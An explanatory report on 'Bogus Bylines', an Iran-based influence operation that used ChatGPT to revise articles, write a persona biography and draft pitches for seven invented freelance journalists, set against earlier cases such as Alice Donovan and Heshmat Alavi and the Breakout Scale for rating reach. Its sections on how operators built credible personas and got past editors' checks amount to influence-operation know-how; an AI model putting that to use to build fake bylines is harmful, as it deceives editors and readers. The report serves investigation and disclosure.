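# Bogus Bylines: an Iran-based operation that published articles under seven invented journalists' names

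## What a covert influence operation is and how its reach is rated

Bogus Bylines is OpenAI's name for an Iran-based influence operation that placed articles in real publications under the names of journalists who did not exist. The operators used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for part of the work. OpenAI made the case public, along with a separate Russian one, in its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* of 8 October 2026. The operators wrote to editors as seven freelance writers and got almost 100 articles published. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that more of them appeared after the US–Iran war began in 2026.

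### Invented authors and arguable opinions

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a similar definition that also covers hiding the actors' aims. The definition does not mention AI, and an operation can meet it without making any false claims.

The basic tool is the persona, an invented person with a name, a biography and often social media accounts, operated by someone else. "False front" is a broader term for any invented journalist, outlet or institute that hides the true source of a message. The Russian operation in the October report used an invented institute, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The center recruited people in the region who, as far as OpenAI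 could tell, did honest research without knowing they were working for Russians.

Operators use false fronts for narrative laundering, which means passing a message through outlets or people that make it look independent of its source. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a long chain of this kind. Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. He was reacting to Polish news coverage of a real event, and the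 Russian role was no longer visible. An invented byline (the author's name printed with an article) achieves the same result in fewer steps, because the editor's decision to publish makes the article look independent.

The message in a covert influence operation may be defensible. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper that warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. The byline was Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the seven personas. A real American could honestly argue that view, and a fact-checker might find nothing to correct. But readers use a byline to decide how much weight an opinion deserves. A freelancer who warns fellow citizens about a war seems to have no stake beyond theirs. Readers would question the motives of a writer in Iran, perhaps a paid one, and the persona exists to prevent those questions.

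Ben Nimmo, a long-time investigator of influence operations, told a committee of Canadian MPs that most of what such operations have posted over the years would break no platform's rules, because it is ordinary opinion for or against some politician. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said the problem was the fake accounts, the coordination between them and the fake websites. He recommended Camille François's framework, which separates actor, behaviour and content, and argued for concentrating on behaviour. In the Florida case, an investigator would learn far more from finding out that the same people ran six other invented writers than from reading the column.

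### What an AI company can and cannot see

Nimmo later worked on this problem at OpenAI. In a company threat report that CyberScoop quotes, Nimmo and a co-author, Flossman, wrote that operators mostly used OpenAI's models after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before they published finished posts. Email and internet providers can observe the earlier phase and social networks the later one, while OpenAI can see the drafts produced in between.

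OpenAI has what a user types or uploads, what the model returns, and data about the account. In the Bogus Bylines accounts, it found prompts mainly in Persian and connections through VPNs, which mask a user's location. Antoniuk recounts that it also found long articles the users wanted improved, pitches (emails offering an article to an editor), and internal reports on the work. None of these is damning on its own; many Persian speakers want help with an English essay, for example. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a group that wants the same help for seven differently named writers, and then a progress report.

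An investigation can also start from a small lead. The Russian case that OpenAI published in August 2026 began with a set of AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian, which is fairly good evidence that they were. OpenAI's investigators then visited the institute's public website, checked 36 articles linked to its supposed experts, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

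OpenAI's models had not produced the website's articles, so the company had no drafts of them and had to compare the published texts, as any outsider would. A few real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

A single AI provider also cannot see much of what an operation does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes AI companies as only one part of a larger online ecosystem, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. For example, the operators of one Russian operation made YouTube videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). OpenAI receives no prompt when an operator writes something by hand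 or with another company's chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it does not always know how users distribute what its products generate.

The client can stay hidden too. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like influence for hire, meaning covert influence work that a company does for a paying client, but NPR reported that OpenAI could not identify who was responsible. Some of what a provider does see is unreliable. The Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in some of them they claimed credit for events they had not caused. Internal reports like these are better evidence of what employees wanted their superiors to believe than of what happened.

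Like everyone else, OpenAI can count the likes, replies, shares and similar reactions to a post, which investigators call engagement, but it has no record of who read an article to the end or changed their opinion as a result.

Anyone can check the articles that Bogus Bylines published. NPR found one persona's posts still up on Daily Kos, a progressive American site. But the link between those posts and ChatGPT accounts in Iran rests on records that only OpenAI holds, so outsiders can't check it.

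### OpenAI's threat reports since 2024

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in 2024. In May of that year it described five covert influence operations that it had disrupted over the previous three months. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one from STOIC, a commercial company in Israel that ran influence operations for hire. The Iranian group, the International Union of Virtual Media, used OpenAI's models to write and translate long articles, much as the Bogus Bylines operators later used ChatGPT to polish theirs. It published the articles on its own website, whereas the Bogus Bylines operators placed theirs on websites that already had readers. None of the five operations reached a substantial audience.

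OpenAI wrote that none of the five operations it reported in May 2024 scored higher than 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. It has published further reports every few months since then and has rated reach the same way throughout.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised that scale. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the first version in 2020, and Nimmo set out a fuller one in a chapter for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). OpenAI therefore rates its cases on a scale created by one of its own report writers, though the criteria are public and anyone can apply them.

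Investigators use the scale to place an operation in one of six categories, based on how many platforms carry its content and how many communities see it. Nimmo took the idea of categories from the grading of tropical storms. He counts social networks, traditional media and the public statements of celebrities as platforms. A community is a group of like-minded people, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local newspaper, who get their news or other content from a common source.

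| Category | Test | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat one message and retweet only each other |
| 2 | Several platforms, but no spread beyond the original community; or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no reaction |
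| 3 | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in four places, from Hong Kong to Venezuela, picked up its posts in late 2020 |
| 4 | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | A politician, pop star or other person with a major following amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, as UK opposition leader, unveiled documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
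| 6 | The operation causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect in the real world or in law, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation known as Indian Chronicles had run |

A high volume of posts does not by itself move an operation out of the lower categories. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts never spread beyond them, because the message reaches only people who already agree with it. OpenAI put a cluster of accounts it named "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because it found activity on one platform and no breakout. Another operation, "Nine-emdash Line", generated a large number of comments across several platforms but was still rated only Category Two. OpenAI noted that often the only accounts replying to its posts were its own.

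From Category Four upward, someone outside the operation brings its claims to their own audience. A newspaper can do this without endorsing a claim, simply by repeating it uncritically to people who had not seen it before. The claim then gains the paper's credibility as well as its reach. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because an electoral candidate who repeats a claim will probably prompt coverage in many outlets at once, and a musician can bring it to people who take no interest in news.

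The definition of the top category has broadened since 2020. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper that proposes a replacement for the scale, summarises the original test as a policy response or a call to violence. The 2022 version covers any direct real-world effect or a credible, specific risk of one, such as when an operator organises protests by two hostile groups at the same time and place. Nimmo also counts a member of a parliament calling for a ban on an organisation because of a false story, which makes the Polish reaction to the school event in Peru a borderline case.

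Bogus Bylines does not fit this scale neatly. The lower categories mostly describe content that starts on social media and may or may not spread beyond it, whereas these operators placed articles directly in publications. Nimmo puts planted articles in Category Four when a national news agency carries them, as India's ANI did with those from Indian Chronicles. But most of the outlets in the Iranian case were small or mid-sized, and the chapter sets no minimum size for a "mainstream" outlet, so any rating of the operation depends partly on how that word is interpreted.

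A single rating also hides differences within a long campaign. Nimmo would rate each moment in such a campaign separately. One Spamouflage video about the epidemic in the United States was a Category Two moment. It was posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures retweeted one another and nobody else joined in. Another of the network's videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. The Iran-based operation published almost 100 articles over fifteen months, and their reach could have varied a lot too.

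The rating does not measure persuasion. Nimmo calls the result "potential impact" and writes that calculating actual impact would need much larger data sets and could only be done after the event. An operation has to be seen to succeed, but wide reach does not show that it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo still thinks a rough measure is useful, because operators like to look more powerful than they are. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, claimed that it had already interfered. Nimmo told the Canadian MPs that it had actually run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone.

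*New Toolkit* argues that the scale suits operations that want to go viral but misjudges those that don't need a large audience. Its example is an influence-for-hire service that used personas to promote political narratives for its clients. Anthropic, another AI company, reported the service in April 2025 and said then that investigators needed additional measures for operations that focus on building relationships and becoming part of a community. The objection partly applies to Bogus Bylines, because a long article in a specialist publication on the Middle East may be meant for a few hundred readers who follow the region closely. A low category would be poor evidence that the article failed to reach those readers.

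## Invented journalists before this case, 2017 to mid-2025

Others used this method before the Iranian operators did. OpenAI noted that the seven writers closely resembled Alice Donovan, a Russian persona, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. Articles under Donovan's name appeared on small American political websites from February 2016, and journalists exposed the persona in late 2017. Other invented writers followed, and most of them had articles published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

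### Alice Donovan

CounterPunch, a left-wing American website, received its first email from Donovan in late February 2016. The sender claimed to be a beginner freelance journalist and offered an article attacking Turkey's president, which the editors declined. Over 18 months, CounterPunch published five of about a dozen pieces that Donovan submitted. The editors later investigated Donovan and found 28 different stories under that name on more than a dozen websites, some left-wing and some right-wing (CounterPunch, *Go Ask Alice*, 2017).

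Most of the articles criticised American foreign policy, especially in Syria. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, reported in its *#TrollTracker* (2018) that they contained mistakes with "the" and possessives that Russian speakers often make in English. It also compared their subjects with those of the Internet Research Agency's tweets. On 20 July 2016, for example, the agency's trolls tweeted about the Republican convention, while Donovan accused the United States of supporting "child beheaders" in Syria. The articles therefore looked like the work of a separate team with military interests.

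In June 2016 Donovan publicised an almost non-existent movement on the website We Are Change, reporting that hundreds of Black Americans had joined a hashtag campaign against Hillary Clinton. DFRLab could find only 39 posts with the hashtag from the days around its launch, nearly all from accounts that had tweeted just once. The group that had supposedly started the campaign had left little trace online. Donovan's article also included an image of a supportive post from the page of a real organisation, but the organisation's president told DFRLab that he had used the hashtag on his personal page and had never written that post.

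The FBI was tracking Donovan throughout but told none of the editors. In September 2017 *The New York Times* listed a Donovan Facebook page among a group of fake American accounts. Facebook had already removed the page because its owner failed an identity check. CounterPunch's editors missed that story and published another Donovan article in October. They found out on 30 November, when a *Washington Post* reporter with a leaked FBI document phoned to ask what they knew about her.

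*Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options* (2017), the *Post*'s account as published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how CounterPunch's editor, Jeffrey St. Clair, tried to find out whether Donovan existed. He emailed her and then messaged her on Twitter. Days later he received a reply that she did not want to talk to anyone "for security reasons". He asked for a photograph of a driver's licence or passport and heard nothing more. In 2018 the special prosecutor Robert Mueller identified Donovan in an indictment as a fictitious American run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, the GRU had also used the persona to create the Facebook page of DCLeaks, a site for hacked emails.

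The editors had never spoken to Donovan and, more basically, had not searched the web for text from her articles. When they finally pasted sentences from them into Google, they found that one piece on Syria had appeared word for word on two other sites, under the name Sophie Mangal, the day they received it. Another Syria piece linked to the Mangal article from which it had copied two paragraphs. An article on Montenegro for other websites copied its opening from one writer and its ending from another.

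CounterPunch wrote to Mangal, who promptly confirmed that the Syria piece was hers and denied knowing Donovan. But Mangal was probably invented too. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* introduced a study, produced for the US Senate, of the GRU's online operations, and Truth or Fiction's *Coordinated Russian Disinformation Could Be ‘Significantly Impactful’* lists a "Sonia Mangal" among the study's fake personas. If this is the same writer, one Russian persona had confirmed to the editors that another had plagiarised her. CounterPunch had noticed that both wrote from the same unusual email service, which only four contributors had used in its last 3,000 or so submissions, but did not know what this meant.

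St. Clair received about 75 pitches a day, and CounterPunch published more than 5,000 articles between Donovan's first and second pieces there. Other editors seem to have cared less. Gordon Duff of Veterans Today, which ran several of the pieces, told the *Post*, "If it's original, I'll publish it," but the Montenegro article he published was not original. CounterPunch also pointed out that a distinctive online footprint is one of the *Post*'s criteria for verifying outside writers. Donovan had such a footprint, which any persona can build in a few months of posting and publishing.

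The audience was small. Donovan had 49 Twitter followers after twenty months, and CounterPunch found no sign that bots or Russian state media had promoted the articles.

### Heshmat Alavi

The next case reached the White House. Heshmat Alavi, supposedly an Iranian activist, took the opposite political side from the Iranian operation, arguing for a harsher American policy towards Tehran. The Intercept's *An Iranian Activist Wrote Dozens of Articles for Right-Wing Outlets* (2019) counted 61 articles under the name on the Forbes website between April 2017 and April 2018. The Hill, the Daily Caller and several other outlets published more. Many of the articles praised the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, or MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group that the US State Department listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012.

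In 2018, *Washington Post* reporters asked the White House for a source for its claim that the nuclear deal had allowed Iran to increase its military budget. An official sent them one of Alavi's Forbes articles.

Hassan Heyrani, a former MEK member, told The Intercept that Alavi had never existed. He said that three members of the group in Albania wrote the articles on their commanders' instructions, and he supplied their names and photographs. Reza Sadeghi, another former member, confirmed that the three people worked on the group's online propaganda, but he had left in 2008, six years before Alavi's Twitter account existed. Sara Zahiri, a researcher, said that people inside Iran knew that Alavi was a group account, but her sources included officials of the Iranian government, the MEK's enemy. None of the publications could confirm that an editor had ever met or spoken to Alavi.

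In a blog post replying under Alavi's name, the writer admitted that the name and photograph were false, said that revealing the real ones would endanger relatives in Iran, and openly supported the MEK. If this was true, Alavi was a pseudonym for a real activist. Al Arabiya English's *Disinformation and disunity* (2019) gave this account some support. The Saudi-owned outlet had published Alavi's columns and, to pay for them, had obtained a copy of a passport in another name. The passport holder had expressed similar views online before Alavi appeared.

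Al Arabiya English called The Intercept's sources biased and repeated the MEK's accusation that Heyrani was an Iranian agent. But it had its own reputation to protect, because it had known the name was false and kept publishing the columns without telling readers. Its spokesman admitted that this broke the outlet's normal procedure.

The two accounts are more compatible than either outlet suggested. A passport is good evidence that a real person was available to receive the fees, but it doesn't show who wrote 61 articles for Forbes in a year. A team could easily have used one member's documents. The name is certainly false, but Heyrani is the main source for the claim that a team used it.

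A publication can use a pen name without deceiving its readers. During the Iraq war, CounterPunch published a defence budget analyst as "Werther" and told readers that the name was false and what he did for a living, so they could take his position into account. Forbes readers had only a biography that described Alavi as an activist with "a passion for equal rights". Forbes's contract required contributors to disclose conflicts of interest, but it relied on them to do so honestly.

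Payment is probably the most useful detail in the case. Forbes, the Daily Caller and The Diplomat paid Alavi nothing. Al Arabiya English did pay, and it routinely asked contributors for a passport in order to pay them. It was the only one of the outlets known to have discovered the false name before The Intercept's report. CounterPunch had not paid Donovan either, and when We Are Change tried to, she always avoided the subject. Opinion sites get many articles free, which removes one occasion when someone would have to ask for a legal name.

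Some editors had already dropped Alavi for other reasons. The Diplomat accepted only a few of Alavi's dozens of pitches, then stopped because the articles fell below its standards. The Daily Caller also complained about quality. After the 2019 report, The Diplomat retracted all five of its Alavi articles, and Alavi's author page at Forbes went offline.

Twitter suspended the account but restored it within days. A source familiar with the decision told Al Arabiya English that Twitter had accepted the account as a credible use of a pseudonym. In April 2020, ten months after the exposure, President Trump shared one of its tweets (The Intercept, 2020). If Heyrani was telling the truth, Trump's share counts as Category Five on Nimmo's scale.

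### The Daily Beast's nineteen commentators

In July 2020 The Daily Beast, an American news site, exposed a group of invented commentators on the Middle East. Kirell (2020), in *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign*, began with Raphael Badani, a columnist for the conservative outlet Newsmax. Badani's biography described him as a "geopolitical risk consultant and interactive simulation designer" and a former analyst for the US Department of Labor. The Washington Examiner and The National Interest had also published him. His profile photographs belonged to a San Diego startup founder, according to Middle East Eye's *Media sites hoodwinked by Middle East propaganda ruse using fake journalists*.

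The Daily Beast counted more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, and The Forward's *Conservative outlets duped into publishing fake Middle East ‘hot takes’* reports 19 invented authors. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates, criticised Qatar and called for a tougher line on Turkey and Iran. These positions suggest whose interests the articles served but do not show who wrote or paid for them.

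The personas looked convincing individually but much less so as a group. Most claimed to be consultants or freelance journalists in European capitals. The Daily Beast found that their LinkedIn pages listed false academic or professional credentials and that their Twitter accounts dated from March or April 2020, although the network's first articles appeared in July 2019. Someone had altered the stolen photographs so that a reverse image search would not find the originals online. The writers linked to one another's work and generally contributed to the same two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now. Those sites probably helped new personas pitch to other editors by giving them published work to show.

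An editor at one of the 46 publications saw one writer with a career and some earlier articles. The habits the invented writers shared became obvious only to reporters who compared the bylines, and no single outlet had much reason to do that.

This campaign is the closest precedent for Bogus Bylines, and on some measures it was larger. It placed about as many articles in roughly a year as the Iranian operation did in fifteen months, and it reached more publications. Its 19 names averaged about five articles each, compared with about fourteen for the Iranian operation's seven. Coda Story reported that several of the portraits were computer-generated, so the operators did use some AI, but they ran the campaign more than two years before ChatGPT was available. A team that could write English and was willing to send a lot of emails could already produce fluent opinion articles in quantity, invent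 careers and get access to dozens of editors.

Twitter suspended 16 of the accounts. The Jerusalem Post removed the one article it had published, and the Jewish News Syndicate began investigating the six it had run. The Post Millennial, a Canadian site, stood by its decision to publish, according to PressProgress' *Post Millennial Journalist Was Created by a Computer* (2020).

### Peace Data and its real freelancers

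In the same year, Russian operators ran Peace Data, a website whose invented staff hired real freelance writers. Graphika linked the operation to the Internet Research Agency, which had recruited freelancers in a similar way in its early days. The agency had once run thousands of accounts to reach a mass audience. Peace Data used only 13 accounts and two pages on Facebook, but it kept its personas consistent across Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, and advertised for writers on freelancing platforms.

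Using real freelancers solved some of the problems with Donovan. A real freelancer can write good English without copying it, answer the phone and produce a passport. The deception was about the employer, so a reader who checked the author would have found a real person. But the operators now had to find readers for an unknown website, whereas Donovan's articles had appeared on sites that already had readers.

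### Iran's earlier ChatGPT accounts

Operators linked to Iran had also tried imitating publications. Groll (2019), in *How Pro-Iran Hackers Spoofed FP and the News Media*, describes a forged article from June 2017 made to look like it came from the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. It falsely reported that a former CIA director had criticised Saudi Arabia's crown prince. The forgers could write whatever they liked because no editor at the magazine saw the article, but they still had to get people to look at the page.

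In August 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iran-linked operation that the industry calls Storm-2035. Its users had produced material for X, Instagram and the operation's own websites. Some of them came back, and OpenAI described their second attempt in June 2025. They wrote prompts in Persian and asked for about a dozen short posts at a time in English or Spanish. X accounts posing as residents of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland or Venezuela then published the posts. Many of these accounts had profile pictures of young women with phones or other objects hiding their faces, and some of the pictures were apparently copied from Pinterest.

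Some of the posts supported Scottish independence, Irish reunification or the rights of Latinos in the United States. Others praised Iran's military strength and claimed that it had forced Washington to negotiate. One account that usually wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about Gaza, probably because an operator used the wrong login.

A typical post got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI put the operation in Category One. Using ChatGPT had removed the language problem that marked Donovan's articles, but it could not give the operation an audience. Nimmo had identified this limit in May 2024. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI can increase output and improve translation, but that operators will still struggle if they have no credible way to put the material in front of people.

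An article in a real publication reaches the outlet's readers instead of a new account's handful of followers, and it appears beside the work of real people. Other writers can cite it without looking careless, as the White House did with Forbes. But the operators give up control to editors, who can refuse a piece. CounterPunch turned down more than half of what Donovan sent. Editors also keep the operators' emails and may later give them to a reporter, or ask the supposed author for a passport.

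### Margaux Blanchard

In 2025 *Wired* and Business Insider removed a series of articles by "Margaux Blanchard" because an AI model had apparently written them, which their editors had not noticed before publication. Сизов (2026) mentions the case in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, a Ukrainian version of a *Washington Post* report on Bogus Bylines, and adds that it was unclear who or what was behind the byline.

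That makes Blanchard hard to classify. The subjects of Donovan's articles suggested a sponsor well before the indictment named one, and the 2020 commentators took a consistent line on the Emirates. Nothing comparable links Blanchard to a government or a cause, so there is no good reason to call the case an influence operation, and whoever was behind it may only have wanted the fees.

The case shows that an invented writer with apparently machine-written articles could get past editors at two large, well-known publications. The *Post* covered the removals in early September 2025, after the first of the Bogus Bylines articles had come out in July.

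## The seven invented writers and how ChatGPT was used

The Iranian operators used four women's names (Sophia Gonzalez, Ericka Feusier, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson) and three men's names (Ervin B. Hoskins, Noah Lamington and Michael Harrison). The Jerusalem Post refers to "at least seven" personas, so OpenAI may not have found them all. According to Mina, a typical biography described a Western freelancer or commentator who followed world politics, wars and human rights. Nearly all of the seven claimed to be American, but Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand.

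Reporters have written much more about some of these personas than about others. Mina lists social media accounts for two of them, and Mina and The Jerusalem Post between them name outlets that published articles under four of the names.

| Persona | Claimed home | Accounts | Outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ervin B. Hoskins | United States | X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Port St. Joe Star, Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor |
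| Noah Lamington | New Zealand | | International Policy Digest |
| Sophia Gonzalez | | | News Register |
| Michael Harrison | | Medium, X, Facebook | |
| Ericka Feusier | | | Eurasia Review, Common Dreams, IA Forum |
| Jenny Williams | | | |
| Alice Johnson | | | |

Names like Michael Harrison and Alice Johnson are hard to check because many real people share them, so an editor who searches for one may still not know whether this particular freelancer exists. A search for a more unusual name, such as Ervin B. Hoskins or Ericka Feusier, probably leads to the persona's own articles and profiles, which can look like confirmation. The operators may not have considered any of this when they chose the names. They may have picked the surname Lamington, for example, by association with the sponge cake popular in Australia and New Zealand.

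### Making a freelancer look real

Freelance writers are convenient to invent because no employer can deny knowing them. The commentators that The Daily Beast exposed in 2020 had claimed specific credentials, which reporters could show were false, but an interest in human rights is much harder to disprove. If the seven biographies were as general as Mina's description of them, fact-checkers had very little to check.

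The operators asked ChatGPT to write Harrison's professional biography. This was a small job, but author biographies follow conventions that a foreign writer can easily get slightly wrong, such as using the third person and listing a few subjects without boasting. Editors often print the biography under the article, so readers see it too.

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German-language report on the case, says that the operators set up accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks to support the bylines. Hoskins had four profiles, three of them on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which all belong to Meta. A person with an Instagram login can open a Threads account in about a minute. Finding all four profiles would therefore show an editor only that someone had registered under that name with two companies. The location details on Hoskins's accounts pointed to Iran.

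The platforms Mina lists for Hoskins and Harrison do not include LinkedIn, which the 2020 commentators and the invented staff of Peace Data had used. A LinkedIn page normally gives employers and dates, which an editor can check with a phone call, so a persona without one may be harder to expose as well as less work to create.

The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, ran one of the columns with an author photograph of Hoskins. Сизов reports that OpenAI's online checking tool identified the picture as made with the company's AI tools. Unlike the rest of the evidence linking the operation to ChatGPT, this check doesn't depend on access to OpenAI's account records, though an outsider still has to trust the tool.

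The result shows which company's products made the picture, but not who asked for it or whether that person used one of the accounts that OpenAI banned. A real freelancer who disliked being photographed could also use a generated portrait. The portrait matters in Hoskins's case because the writer also had no verifiable past and the accounts pointed to Iran.

Earlier operators had more trouble with photographs. The people behind the 2020 commentators stole pictures of real people, and reporters traced one picture to its owner. A generated face has no original to find. It can leave other traces, as the Hoskins portrait did, but an editor has to know that a checking tool exists and think to use it on a columnist's photograph. Finding nothing with the tool would not have proved much, since the operators could have used another company's image generator.

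The operators could produce the biography, the profiles and the portrait themselves, but the most convincing item, an article in an edited publication, needed an editor's approval. Once one was accepted, the next editor could find it when looking up the writer. Some platforms didn't require an editor's approval. Anyone can post essays on Medium, and the Daily Kos contributions appeared in a section where users publish directly. The operators could therefore give a persona a small body of work before pitching to any editor. The 2020 network had relied on two websites for much the same purpose, but a Daily Kos page is free to run and American editors recognise the name.

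Mina points out that an editor who looked up one of these writers might have found earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seemed to corroborate one another. All of them came from the same people, who could easily make them match, so several matching items were no better evidence than one. An earlier article is slightly better evidence, because an editor approved it, but that editor may have relied on the same profiles.

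Inventing a writer is in some ways easier than imitating one. Mina compares Bogus Bylines with a case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which an operator gave its Claude model roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to copy his style. The operator then used the output in conversations with people who did not know he was being impersonated. There is no evidence that the two operations were connected. The impersonator needed thousands of samples because people who knew the activist's writing might have noticed a difference. Nobody knew how Ervin Hoskins wrote, so any competent prose would do. But the Bogus Bylines operators had to build seven reputations from nothing, while the impersonator could exploit one that the activist had already earned.

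In the documented examples, ChatGPT wrote a biography for one persona, and OpenAI's tools made a portrait for another. That is more modest than The Jerusalem Post's claim that Iran used AI to create the personas. Langmoen also introduces the case that way in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, an article from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. AI made parts of the disguise easier to produce, but people apparently did the rest by hand, including opening the accounts, answering editors' emails and tracking which writer had sent what to whom.

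### From draft to pitch

The operators connected to ChatGPT through VPNs, which is weak evidence of bad intentions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Iran, so an Iranian student who wants help with an essay also needs a VPN. The same is true for users in Russia. In its August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, OpenAI wrote that it does not allow access from Russia and that the institute's operators had used VPNs to get around this.

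The operators wrote their instructions in Persian, although the articles were in English. ChatGPT can follow an instruction in one language about a text in another, so an operator could explain in Persian what was wrong with an English column. Iran Journal says that the accounts produced finished texts in both languages. The articles were for English-speaking readers, so the Persian texts were presumably for something else, perhaps the internal reports that the operators also wrote.

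This arrangement lowers the standard of English that an operator needs, but somebody still had to read the revised column and judge whether it kept the intended argument and tone. People can usually read a foreign language better than they can write it, so an editing tool is very useful to a team like this one. A Persian speaker's draft contains English mistakes similar to those in Alice Donovan's articles, and ChatGPT can correct them before any editor sees them.

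Mina reports that the operators then gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. Many publications post such guidelines for outside writers. They typically cover maximum length, the subjects the editors want, and whether the outlet accepts previously published work.

The operators probably did this because editors had refused much of what Donovan and Heshmat Alavi sent them. An editor with dozens of pitches to get through needs quick reasons to say no, such as an article being twice the permitted length. A real freelancer learns what each outlet wants by reading it and being refused, but the operators could learn some of this by comparing two documents.

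The operators could use ChatGPT to check whether a draft was too long or too academic for an outlet, but not whether the editor was tired of the subject. Guidelines are short, and editors have preferences they never write down. An editor who had already run three columns on Iran that week, for example, might not want a fourth.

After the assessment, ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could approve. A person could therefore check each article before it went out, unlike in the automated posting that people often associate with AI propaganda. Mina's account does not show how carefully anyone did this. The operators had good reason to be careful, because a nonsensical column can lose an outlet for good and may prompt its editor to look more closely at the author, whereas a nonsensical social media post has almost no consequences.

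The last request to ChatGPT was for the pitch. Mina and Iran Journal both say that ChatGPT composed the emails to editors, while The Jerusalem Post says that the operators used it to improve their pitches. Both could be true of different emails. The pitch matters because it is usually the first thing an editor reads from an unknown writer. It has to explain the article in a few lines, introduce the author, and sound like the person in the biography. An awkward email from a supposed American might have raised doubts before the editor had opened the article.

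Iran Journal says that the operators offered the finished articles to small and mid-sized online outlets around the world. OpenAI found almost 100 that were published, but that total cannot show how well the method worked without the number of refused pitches. If the operators sent 150 pitches, they did better than most freelancers, but if they sent 5,000, editors rejected nearly all of them.

Many honest freelancers now work this way, apart from the false name. A chatbot that refused such requests would turn away a lot of legitimate writers and delay the operators only until they found another chatbot. The request for Harrison's biography was slightly stranger, but people often ask for help with their own biographies, and it is hard to tell from a single conversation whether a freelancer is invented.

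### Edited by AI or written by AI

Many headlines went further than this account of the workflow. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' stories, summarised a *Washington Post* report under a headline about "AI-Written Articles" and put the number of AI-generated articles at about 100. Сизов's headline called the articles fakes created by AI. The Jerusalem Post used "AI articles" in a subheading, but reported that the operators used the model to improve long articles.

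An article is AI-written if a model produced the text from an instruction, and AI-edited if the model changed a text somebody supplied. Mina, Iran Journal and The Jerusalem Post all draw on OpenAI's report and describe users who had ChatGPT revise or improve articles. Their accounts support "AI-edited" and deserve more weight than Newsroom America's, because they describe the method in more detail and Newsroom America was summarising a newspaper's summary of the report.

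The stronger wording is understandable. OpenAI's investigators found texts that ChatGPT had generated, including social media comments. The Jerusalem Post writes that the accounts generated content in Persian and English, and a hurried reader could easily assume that this included the articles. "AI-generated" also fits in a headline more easily than "revised with AI to suit an outlet's submission guidelines". Antoniuk's article is more careful, saying in its summary that the fake journalist identities "had help from" ChatGPT accounts.

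Even so, "edited" can mean anything from correcting a dozen small errors in an essay to replacing every sentence and keeping only the argument. In the second case, most of the published wording would be ChatGPT's, and calling the article AI-written would be only a mild exaggeration. The accounts of the case describe requests to improve, revise and adapt, and it is unclear from those verbs how much of the original text survived.

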